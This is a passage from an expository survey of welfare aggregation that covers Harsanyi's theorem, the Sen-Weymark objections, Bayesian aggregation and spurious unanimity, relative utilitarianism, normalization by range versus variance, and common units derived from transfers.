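Its ranking also can't depend on whether everyone is rich or desperately poor, since adding a constant to everyone's utility doesn't affect comparisons of levels or gains. Roberts observes that these two limitations don't trouble utilitarians or supporters of maximin, who don't want their attitude to inequality to vary. Anyone with a more moderate view needs an independent measure of welfare.

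Such a yardstick removes only the limitations caused by missing the information it supplies. If it fixes only the unit, the Kolm-Pollak family can respond to the size of the gap between people, but still not to general poverty. If it also fixes the zero, the group can respond to both. Medicine may offer a yardstick of this kind. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), which takes increasing or decreasing aversion to inequality as a central condition, notes that medical ethics often measures utility in life-years or chances of survival. Life-years have a non-arbitrary zero, and a year is the same length for everyone, but this doesn't establish that a year of life is worth the same to everyone.

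## Averaging under risk and disagreement about probabilities

Most policies have uncertain results, so a group usually has to choose between lotteries rather than known outcomes. In 1955 Harsanyi showed that this gives the group a reason to add its members' utilities, even if nobody has established a common unit beforehand.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose every member of a group has a von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) preference over lotteries, and the group has one too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, which is Pareto indifference applied to lotteries. Choose any vNM utility functions u₁, …, u_N for the members and v for the group. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem states that there are numbers a₁, …, a_N and b such that, for every alternative x,

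v(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + a_Nu_N(x) + b.

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, so a group that always preferred the opposite of what its members unanimously preferred would satisfy it. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the version that excludes this by assuming strong Pareto, which guarantees at least one set of weights that are all positive.

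An example with two people shows where the sum comes from.

| | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Group | 3 | 4 | 1 | ? |

A lottery that yields D with probability 0.6, E with probability 0.3 and F with probability 0.1 has an expected utility of 0.6 for person 1 and 0.3 for person 2, the same as G. Both people are therefore indifferent between the lottery and G, so the group must be too. The group's utility for G is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1. The formula 2u₁ + 3u₂ + 1 also gives 3, 4, 1 and 3.1 for D, E, F and G.

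The general proof has three steps:

1. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the list of its members' expected utilities.
2. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two lotteries people face. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between its values for the two lotteries, and so is the group's. The same holds for any other mixing probability.
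3. A function that preserves mixtures in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the group violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its utility is still close to a weighted sum.

The theorem also extends to people who cannot always rank two lotteries. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) give each person a set of utility functions. The person considers one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. They require that if no member considers one lottery at least as good as another, the group doesn't either. If there is also a pair of outcomes that all the functions rank the same way, then for any choice of one function from each member's set, some weighted sum of the chosen functions must be among the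 group's own utility functions.

Adding utilities normally requires a common unit, and Harsanyi's conditions seem to produce one without assuming it. d'Aspremont and Mongin explain how in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Under independence, one of the vNM axioms, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which is better. Such mixing multiplies everyone's utilities by the same factor and adds a constant that can differ from person to person. If the group uses a single ordering of utility vectors, independence therefore amounts to requiring that the ordering stay the same when everyone's unit changes by the same factor and each person's zero changes separately. This requirement leads to the sum, but it doesn't determine how large one person's unit is compared with another's.

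### One profile and many possible weights

Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Arrow's, and with Schmeidler and Kalai's version for vNM preferences, because it concerns only one profile. If person 1's preferences changed, the group could choose completely new weights. But a rule that uses people's preferences over lotteries to select positive weights for every possible profile must violate independence.

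Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out that the weights can be absorbed into the utility functions, so the claim that everyone has equal weight has no meaning until someone chooses the scales of those functions.

In Profile 1, the theorem excludes no vNM preference the group might adopt, because every such preference is a sum with positive weights. Half of person 1's row plus the other two rows gives A, B and C 1.3 each, so a change from one lottery to another can't benefit anyone without harming someone else, and strong Pareto never favours either lottery. Equal weights put A first, doubling person 2's weight puts B first, and weights of 1, 2 and 3 put C first, with totals of 3.4 for A, 2.6 for B and 3.6 for C. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*,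 notes that profiles with at least as many people as outcomes typically have this problem, and that a theory which leaves the weights open may then give no guidance.

The weights can be ambiguous even after we fix everyone's scale. If person 3's utility is always the sum of the other two people's, then u₁ + u₂ + u₃ equals 3u₁ + 3u₂ − u₃, so the same group preference can be represented with equal weights or with a negative weight for person 3. The ambiguity disappears if, for each person, there are two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not.

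d'Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights by adding anonymity. They keep people's preferences fixed but let their vNM scales vary. This gives the plain sum of whatever numbers the group receives, so the group still has to settle how to put everyone on one scale.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

Even if people agree on the weights, the sum might not be a sum of welfare. The 0.6 that person 1 gives B in Profile 1 describes a choice between B and a gamble. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to add up how well off people are and were not concerned with gambles. Sen objected that in Harsanyi's result "there is no independent concept of individual utilities" that add up to social welfare.

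If each person's vNM utility is the square root of their welfare, they are indifferent between a welfare of 4 for certain and an even chance of 16 or 0.

| | Welfare | Total welfare | vNM utilities | Total vNM utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (16, 0) | 16 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| y | (6.25, 6.25) | 12.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | 5 |

A utilitarian who adds welfare chooses x, but the sum of vNM utilities favours y. The economist John Weymark strengthened the objection in 1991. The vNM axioms are about preferences, and we could also represent those preferences by, for example, the squares of people's expected utilities. The group's function would then not be a sum of its members' functions, even though nobody's preferences had changed. On this view, the sum results from how we chose to represent the preferences.

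Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted people to act like utilitarians and then disguise this by refusing to call vNM utility welfare. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends a version of this reply. She suggests that before decision theory, words like "well-being" may not have been precise enough to settle whether the step from 0 to 4 was as large as the step from 4 to 16. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to make the word precise by using choices under risk. This is a good defence of his vocabulary, but it won't persuade someone who, like Sen, thinks they can compare the two steps without mentioning gambles.

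Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen on his own terms. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. Each person's welfare and vNM utility need only rank these outcomes in the same order, so one could be the square root of the other. Their crucial assumption is that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference.

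Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the utilitarian's ranking of riskless outcomes also follows a weighted sum of vNM utilities. Two sums can rank a sufficiently rich set of outcomes the same way only if each person's term in one is a linear function of that person's term in the other. Each person's welfare and vNM utility can therefore differ only in zero and unit, so anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

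The square-root example shows how much depends on the crucial assumption. An even chance of (16, 0) or (0, 16) in welfare gives each person an expected vNM utility of 2, the same as (4, 4) for certain. Everyone is therefore indifferent, and Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent too. But total welfare is 16 however the gamble turns out and 8 under the certain option, so a utilitarian who obeys the vNM axioms must prefer the gamble. This utilitarian can't meet both of Harsanyi's conditions, so Fleurbaey and Mongin's theorem doesn't apply.

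Their argument refutes the charge that Harsanyi's theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, because a utilitarian who accepts his conditions has to measure welfare by vNM utility, up to a choice of zero and unit. But Sen can use the same argument to say that a utilitarian with an independent measure of welfare should reject the conditions. In the example, somebody who adds the square roots of welfare, and so gives priority to the worse off, meets both conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin don't claim to have justified utilitarianism, and they accept that their weights may be unequal.

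Fairness gives another reason to doubt the conditions. Suppose two people need the same indivisible drug, and each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. The sum of their expected utilities is 1 whether the group gives the drug to person 1, gives it to person 2 or tosses a coin. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is fairer must reject the independence axiom for the group, as the economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967.

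Pareto indifference for lotteries also conflicts with a concern for equality. An even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, and so does an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0). The group must therefore be indifferent between the two gambles, although the first is certain to leave one person worse off than the other.

### A bet that both people favour for opposite reasons

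So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave axioms for people who form their own probabilities. A person who satisfies the axioms acts as if maximizing *subjective expected utility*, the expected value of their utility function according to their own probabilities. A group might want to maximize subjective expected utility too, by combining its members' utilities and combining their beliefs.

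Suppose a town can hold a festival in the park, hold it in the square or cancel it. Person 1 cares only about having it in the park, and person 2 only about having it in the square. Under the plan *park-if-win*, the festival is in the park if the home team wins a football match and in the square otherwise. *Square-if-win* reverses the two places.

| | Chance of a home win | Park | Square | Cancelled | Park-if-win | Square-if-win |
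|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Averaged beliefs and utilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both people strongly prefer park-if-win, because each expects to get their favourite place. But a group that averages their beliefs and their utilities is indifferent between the plans, which violates weak Pareto.

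Other weights only help if the group gives up on compromise. Let q be the group's probability of a home win, and let it weight person 1's utility by w and person 2's by 1 − w. Its expected utility for park-if-win exceeds that for square-if-win by

(2q − 1)(2w − 1).

This is positive only if q and w are both above ½ or both below it. The group must therefore lean towards the same person in its beliefs and in its tastes. Suppose it leans towards person 1. Some further bets then force it the rest of the way:

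1. Add a spinner that both people expect to stop on green with probability 0.26. The festival is in the park if the home team wins and the spinner stops on green, in the square if the team doesn't win, and cancelled otherwise. Compare this plan with one that swaps the park and the square. Person 1 prefers the original by 0.208 to 0.2, and person 2 prefers it by 0.8 to 0.052. The group agrees only if 0.26q is greater than 1 − q, so q must be above 0.79.
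2. Person 1 still prefers the original plan if the chance of green is just above 0.25, and then q must be almost 0.8. Pareto also keeps the group's probability between its members' probabilities, so q is exactly 0.8, which is person 1's belief.
3. Now compare having the festival in the square only if the team fails to win with having it in the square only if the team wins. In all other cases it is cancelled. Person 1 doesn't care, and person 2 prefers the former by 0.8 to 0.2. With q at 0.8, the group prefers the latter unless w is 1, in which case it is indifferent.

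Strong Pareto requires the group to side with person 2 in the last comparison, so no group preference works. Weak Pareto doesn't apply there, because person 1 is indifferent. But a tiny extra chance of the park would make both people strictly prefer the plan that person 2 favours. The group could then agree with them only if w were 1, which would mean copying both person 1's beliefs and person 1's tastes.

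In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1993) proves in general that when people's beliefs and utilities are sufficiently diverse, the weaker Pareto conditions lead to some form of dictatorship and strong Pareto leads to impossibility. The group can avoid these results if everyone has the same beliefs, in which case Harsanyi's theorem applies again, or if everyone has the same utilities. Special relationships between people's beliefs or utilities can also make compromise possible. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that even if the group can depart from subjective expected utility and treat its members' beliefs flexibly, Pareto still tends to make the group ignore somebody.

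### Spurious unanimity

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, blames the Pareto principle. The two people in the festival example agree on a plan only because they disagree about both the match and the festival, and the disagreements cancel out. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*. He argues that an observer who adopts people's preferences should do so because of their reasons, and here the reasons contradict each other. This leaves the observer without a reason to favour the plan, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

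*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each has a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for not fighting and −5 for losing, and each is 85 per cent sure that he will win. The duel's expected utility is then 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 for each man, so both want to fight. But one of them will die, and whoever it is, their utilities will add up to −4, compared with 0 if they don't fight. The duel therefore has a lower total utility than peace, whatever anyone believes about who will win.

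Votes on voting rules can have the same flaw. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds rule because each side believes it has more than two thirds of the voters.

People can reach a spurious agreement even when they consider the same probabilities plausible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows this with two politicians. Suppose both accept any probability of some event between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give the first politician 1 if the event occurs and −3 if it doesn't, and the second −3 if it occurs and 1 if it doesn't. The first politician expects to gain 0.2 if the probability is 0.8, and the second expects to gain 0.2 if it is 0.2. So neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. If the group has to respect that agreement, it can't say that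 the status quo is at least as good either, although the politicians' average payoff from the reform is −1 at every probability.

### Averaging beliefs and utilities separately

Gilboa and colleagues apply Pareto indifference only to acts for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. (In Savage's terms, an act is anything whose outcome depends on the state of the world.) These acts work like Harsanyi's lotteries, so the group's utility must again be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. More surprisingly, the group's probabilities must also be a weighted sum of its members' probabilities.

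The proof begins with an event that everybody considers as likely to occur as not. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event occurs and winning it if the event doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. The proof then extends this agreement to a linear formula for all events. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the formula doesn't determine the weights, and they can be negative unless the group adds further conditions.

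Brandl's rule fixes the weights in both sums. It sets aside anyone who is indifferent among all acts, averages the other people's beliefs with equal weights, and adds their utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1, as in relative utilitarianism. The group then chooses the act with the highest expected total under the average belief. In Brandl's example, a gamble yields a in one state of the world and b in the other, and the alternative is c for certain.

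| | Chance of the state that yields a | a | b | c | Gamble | c for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Person 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Brandl's rule | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |

Person 1 is indifferent and person 2 prefers the gamble, yet the rule ranks c well above it. The rule therefore violates strong Pareto and satisfies only the restricted condition of Gilboa and colleagues. The violation is easy to defend here because both people would prefer c if they assigned the same probability, anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9, to the state that yields a.

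A group that wants to keep the full Pareto principle can add up each person's expected utility under that person's own beliefs, which gives a total of 1.8 for the gamble and 1.7 for c. Yves Sprumont characterized this method in 2019, again with utilities that run from 0 to 1. But the group then no longer has a single belief that explains its choices.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a requirement between the full and the restricted principle in strength. The group must follow a unanimous preference only if some shared belief would lead everyone to that preference. The festival plan fails this test because person 1 would prefer it only if a home win were more likely than not, and person 2 only if it were less likely than not.

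Brandl derives his rule from six conditions, of which two are the most important. *Restricted monotonicity* applies when the group is indifferent between f and g, and a person who was indifferent among all acts comes to prefer f to g. The group must then prefer f too, but only if the person's new belief and the group's old one give the same probabilities to the outcomes of each act. *Independence of redundant acts* weakens Arrow's independence. It lets the group ignore an act only if everyone is indifferent between that act and one of those that remain. This keeps people's weights the same in every profile, and anonymity then makes them equal.

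The other conditions require continuity and require the group to be indifferent when everyone in it is indifferent, and they prevent anyone from imposing their belief on the group. The theorem needs at least three people and four outcomes, and it excludes profiles in which any two people's utilities are either the same or exactly opposed.

Averaging beliefs works poorly when people have different private information. Suppose two people think three horses are equally likely to win a race. One then learns that horse 1 can't run, and the other learns that horse 2 can't. Each now gives horse 3 a probability of one half, so the average is also one half. But together they know that horse 3 will win. Brandl points out that a geometric mean of their beliefs gives the right answer, because it assigns probability zero to any horse that either person has ruled out.

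Mongin gives an example in which the geometric mean also fails. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then report the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball reports 0.1, since the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both report 0.1, any average of their reports is 0.1. But an observer who understands the set-up can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. Once the two people hear each other's reports, they can infer this too, and both raise their probability to 1.

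## Putting everyone on one scale before averaging

Harsanyi's theorem leaves open the weights in the group's sum. Relative utilitarianism settles them by rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best before adding them. The group's number for x is then the sum, over all people i, of

(uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest utilities that person i gives to any alternative. Anyone who is indifferent among all the alternatives gets 0 throughout and has no influence.

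Each term is a ratio between gaps, so it stays the same whatever zero and unit the person uses. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) defends rescaling partly as a matter of fairness. Without rescaling, a rule that adds utilities favours the people whose numbers are most magnified, and a rule based on the lowest utility favours the people whose numbers are smallest.

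### The same two alternatives, with and without a third

Suppose that three people evaluate x, y and z.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2, each | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Here y wins. If z becomes unavailable and the group rescales everyone's utilities for x and y, x wins by 2 to 1:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2, each | 1 | 0 |
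| Person 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 |

Nobody has changed their mind about x or y. Persons 1 and 2 each preferred x to y by 0.4 when z was at the bottom of their scale, and rescaling stretches this gap to 1. Person 3's preference for y already covered the whole scale, so it stays at 1.

With only two alternatives, everyone who isn't indifferent has a utility gap of 1 between them, so relative utilitarianism becomes a majority vote. A group that rescales utilities separately for each pair therefore gets the majority cycle in Profile 1.

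In the example, z could not win, because everybody prefers y to it. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, report that Arrow called 0-to-1 scaling "extremely unsatisfactory" because alternatives like z can affect the result. They instead measure each person's range over efficient lotteries only. A lottery is efficient if no other lottery makes someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Here the efficient lotteries are those between x and y. The scale of persons 1 and 2 then runs from 0.6 to 1 whether or not z is available, and x wins either way.

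This repair works only for inefficient alternatives. If person 3 gives y 0.9 and z 1, z becomes efficient because it is now person 3's favourite. When the scale includes z, y beats x by 2.1 to 2, but removing z makes x win again, by 2 to 1.

Gonczarowski and Segev's six axioms determine a ranking and, once one unit is chosen for all possible groups, a number for each alternative. Most work on relative utilitarianism leaves these numbers open. Each number is the alternative's average loss compared with the best alternative. In the original example, it is 0 for x, 1/3 for y and 1.5 for z.

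### How much of independence survives

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets a weakened version of Arrow's conditions for preferences over lotteries. The main change is to independence, which now allows the group to consider how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. They also show that none of their axioms follows from the others.

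Their remaining independence condition applies only to *redundant* alternatives. An alternative is redundant if some lottery over the others is exactly as good for everybody. Suppose w has a utility of 0.8 for persons 1 and 2 and 0.5 for person 3. All three are indifferent between w and an even chance of x or y, so w must not affect how the group ranks x and y. But z isn't redundant, because persons 1 and 2 like it less than any lottery between x and y, so the condition allows z to affect that ranking.

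Dhillon and Mertens avoid the reversal by fixing the scale on a "universal" set of alternatives that includes everyone's best and worst. If z belongs to that set, it stays on the scale even when it becomes unavailable, and y keeps its lead. This method requires knowing what people think of alternatives the group cannot choose.

Other axioms lead to relative utilitarianism. Dhillon published a derivation in 1998, but Börgers and Choo found a counterexample to it in 2017. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, repair the argument by requiring that if two separate subgroups both prefer one lottery to another, their union must prefer it too. Relative utilitarianism meets this condition even though it fails Mori's test, in which a bloc's preference replaces those of its members.

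Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also assume that everybody ranks some pair of lotteries the same way. With at least four people and sufficiently varied preferences, the group must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities, and each person's weight can depend only on that person's identity and preferences. Anonymity removes the dependence on identity. The weights could still depend on preferences in many ways, and only a further independence condition makes them give everyone's weighted utilities the same range.

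Karni and Weymark (2024) instead start from Harsanyi's conditions and add an impartiality condition. It applies when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent. This is a natural idea of impartiality, but it requires a standard for when two people's preferences are equally strong.

### The options available and the options possible

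Peitler and Schlag make the choice of scale explicit by distinguishing the *menu*, which contains the alternatives now available, from the set of all possible alternatives. Their planner evaluates lotteries over the menu. As basic conditions, the planner's preferences must satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) axioms, respect strong Pareto and treat people anonymously. Arrow's framework adds two more conditions. Independence rules out using preferences about alternatives off the menu. Menu independence requires that removing alternatives from the menu not change how the planner evaluates the rest.

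No rule meets all five conditions, so Peitler and Schlag weaken one of the two restrictions at a time, using the idea of a *comparable* alternative. An alternative is comparable to a set of others if each person likes it exactly as much as some lottery over that set. This means everyone places it somewhere between their best and worst alternatives in the set.

Comparable alternatives need not be redundant, because different people may need different lotteries. Suppose v has utilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2 for the three people in the example. Person 1 is indifferent between v and a lottery that yields x with probability 0.25 and y otherwise. The probability of x has to be 0.75 for person 2 and 0.8 for person 3. So v is comparable to x and y but not redundant, while z is neither comparable nor redundant.

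Peitler and Schlag prove two theorems:

| Condition kept in full | Condition weakened | The only rule left |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Menu independence, which now covers only the removal of alternatives comparable to those that remain | Add utilities that run from 0 to 1 over the menu |
| Menu independence | Independence, which now covers only preferences about comparable alternatives off the menu | Add utilities that run from 0 to 1 over all possible alternatives |

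If only alternatives on the menu may count, the ends of each person's scale must come from the menu. Removing z then moves the lower end for persons 1 and 2, which violates menu independence. If removing alternatives from the menu must not matter, the ends must come from the full set of possible alternatives, and the planner has to consider preferences about things nobody can have. Comparable alternatives never move the ends, so they can be left out under both rules.

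The ends of the scale alone don't explain why everyone gets the same weight. Peitler and Schlag's proof that the weights are equal uses *polar* alternatives, each of which is best for one person and worst for everyone else. We can add three to the example, with utilities of (1, 0, 0) for e, (0, 1, 0) for f and (0, 0, 1) for g.

1. If the menu contains only e, f and g, the planner is indifferent among them. Swapping two people has the same effect as swapping the names of two alternatives, anonymity makes the first swap harmless, and the other conditions make the second harmless too.
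2. Everyone has both a 0 and a 1 among e, f and g, so x, y and z are comparable to them. Adding x, y and z to the menu therefore leaves the planner indifferent among e, f and g.
3. By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner ranks the enlarged menu by a weighted sum of utilities. This sum gives e the weight of person 1, f the weight of person 2 and g the weight of person 3, so the three weights must be equal.
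4. Everyone also has a 0 and a 1 among x, y and z, so the planner can remove e, f and g without changing the evaluation of x, y and z. Independence then makes it irrelevant what anyone thinks of e, f and g, so the weights are equal even when no polar alternatives exist.

This is the argument for scaling over the menu, and the proof for the other rule is similar. Both theorems assume at least 2N + 4 possible alternatives for N people. With fewer than 2N + 1 alternatives, other rules also meet the conditions.

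The two rules can disagree about policy. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist with no production costs can charge students $20 and adults $35. The government is considering requiring a single price, which would be $30. Consumer surplus is how much more buyers would have been willing to pay than they do pay.

| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Students, from 0 to 1 | Adults, from 0 to 1 |
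|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The last two columns use all possible prices, from zero up to the point where nobody buys. A single price gives a total surplus of $82,500, compared with $71,250 for separate prices. But on the 0-to-1 scale, a single price lowers each student's score by about 0.19 and raises each adult's by only about 0.08, so separate prices have the higher average if students make up more than about 29 per cent of the buyers. If the scale covers only the two policies being compared, the policy that the larger group prefers has the higher average. With 40 per cent students, the planner would therefore allow separate prices under the all-prices scale and ban them under the two-policy scale.

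Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling over all possible alternatives for public policy, where a government often makes a series of decisions that should be consistent. They recommend scaling over the menu for bargaining, and for settings that put no natural limits on people's utilities. They also warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice. The danger remains even when the scale covers all possible alternatives, because someone still has to decide what is possible. That is harder for health policy, where the worst possible outcome is unclear, than for market prices, which have clear limits.

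In bargaining, the outcome if talks fail provides a natural zero. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) assigns 0 to that outcome and 1 to each person's best acceptable alternative, then maximizes the sum. When only one of two people can get their best alternative, as in Diamond's example of the indivisible drug, the sum is the same whether an arbitrator picks one of them or tosses a coin. The product of their utilities, which Nash's rule maximizes, is 0 if the arbitrator picks and 0.25 if a coin decides, so Nash's rule requires the coin toss. This violates the vNM axioms, under which a lottery can't be better than every outcome it might yield.

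Peitler argues that the coin appeals to people partly for reasons the example should leave out. They may enjoy being treated equally in public, or they may distrust the arbitrator. A fair test would have an unbiased arbitrator toss the coin in secret. This argument explains away some of the intuition, but someone who thinks each person is owed a chance can still prefer the secret toss.

### Equal ranges or equal variances

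Equal ranges are only one way to give people an equal say. In 1970 Sen pointed out that a group could just as well set the utility of each person's worst alternative to 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. This resembles giving everyone one vote to divide among the alternatives.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, object that such a rule gives opposite preferences unequal weight. Suppose one person's utilities for four alternatives are (1, 1, 1, 0) and another's are (0, 0, 0, 1). Sen's scaling turns the first person's utilities into (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) and leaves the second's unchanged. The two people disagree only about whether the last alternative is better or worse than the others, yet the second person's opinion counts three times as much.

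Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mainly consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct and wants to give each one fair weight. Theories take the place of people, and the mathematics is the same. They propose giving everyone's utilities the same *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean. This means dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

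| | a | b | c | d | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Persons 2 and 3, each | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Sum with equal ranges | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | |
| Sum with equal variances | 5.4 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 | |

Alternative a wins when everyone's utilities are scaled to the same range, and b wins when they are scaled to the same variance. Person 1 rates each alternative as either good or bad, so in most choices between two alternatives, person 1's ratings differ by the full length of the scale. For persons 2 and 3, the difference is usually smaller. Equal ranges therefore give person 1 more influence over a typical choice, and equal variances reduce this advantage.

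The advantage can be enormous. In an example from the paper, Sophie is 99 per cent sure of a version of utilitarianism on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on utilitarianism. Sophie would then have to tell the truth, even if she were only 0.000001 per cent confident in the second theory.

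But variance depends on how many alternatives of each kind are on the list. Suppose d is a road, and the planners replace it with three versions that differ only in the colour of their signs. Nobody's range changes, but the standard deviation falls to 0.47 for person 1 and rises to 0.39 for each of the other two, and a now beats b by 5.20 to 5.13. A copy of an alternative is always comparable to the original, so giving everyone equal variance violates even Peitler and Schlag's weakened conditions.

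Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that calculating variance requires a measure of how much each option counts. They suggest using the probabilities the decision-maker would assign to the options before having any evidence. One person has one such set of probabilities, but the members of a group would have to agree on one.

They also prefer to scale over all the decisions that someone might face, which corresponds to Peitler and Schlag's full set. Scaling within each decision leads to cycles and assumes that every decision matters equally to everyone. Their case for variance is tentative. They formalize equal say in two ways and derive equal variances from both, but equal ranges from only one. In the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, one of their collaborators admits that "In a certain sense, this work failed" and adds that no scaling method that respects Pareto and has no dictator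 can be independent of irrelevant alternatives.

### People with little or much at stake

When a scale covers only a few options, it is hard to defend equal ranges by claiming that the distance from worst to best is the same for everyone. That would mean the fifth child in Pearce's example has no more at stake in her own death than another child has in a toy.

The claim is more plausible for a scale that runs from the worst to the best life imaginable, but then remote possibilities affect ordinary decisions. Suppose person 1 in the example with x, y and z dreads a fourth, very unlikely alternative and gives it a utility of −9. Rescaling gives this alternative 0, z 0.9, y 0.96 and x 1. Person 1's preference for x over y shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04, so person 1 loses nine tenths of their influence over the choice among the other three alternatives.

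Another defence of using the same range for everyone is that it is fairer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the *utility monster*, an imaginary person whose preferences are so strong that they would decide almost everything if utilities were simply added up. People might think this unfair and give the monster the same range as everyone else, even if they agree that it has more at stake.

Equal ranges can also protect people who benefit less than others. In the earlier example, person 2's disability halved the utility of any income, so they got only £20 out of £100 under the ordinary sum. If both people's utilities run from 0 to 1 over the possible divisions, the halving disappears and the sum is highest when each gets £50.

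But suppose an illness makes money twice as useful to person 2, who needs it for treatment. The ordinary sum would give person 2 £80, while rescaling to equal ranges would again give each person £50. Rescaling removes the difference between someone who gets little out of money and someone who urgently needs it. This is acceptable in an election, where most people think voters should have equal influence however much they care. It is much harder to defend when used by an official whose job is to find out who needs help most.

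### A common unit from transfers

Such an official needs a unit that doesn't depend on each person's own extremes. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, the 2026 paper by Peter Caradonna and Zachary Raines that derives a common unit from transfers, describes what this would take. A transfer φₜ turns any social state s into another state, φₜ(s), with t more units of something, such as money or the probability of a prize. Adding nothing changes nothing, and adding t units and then t′ units is the same as adding t + t′. The transfer gives people a common unit if

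uᵢ(φₜ(s)) = uᵢ(s) + t

for every person i, every state s and every feasible t. The transfer is defined without mentioning anyone's preferences, so it can serve as an external measuring rod.

A common unit requires a transfer that raises everyone's utility at the same rate, and many groups have no such transfer. Caradonna and Raines give a test for smooth utilities that uses each person's gradient, which records how fast their utility rises in every direction. If a weighted sum of the gradients is zero at some state, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative, the group has no common unit. A transfer that raised everyone's utility at a rate of 1 would also raise the weighted sum of their utilities at a rate of 1, but at that state the sum's rate of change is zero in every direction. Under a mild regularity condition, passing the test at every state also guarantees a common unit.

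The preferences in Profile 1 have no common unit, however each person's utilities are scaled, because no change in the probabilities of A, B and C can benefit all three people. Relative utilitarianism still ranks A first there, but this theory can't justify the ranking.

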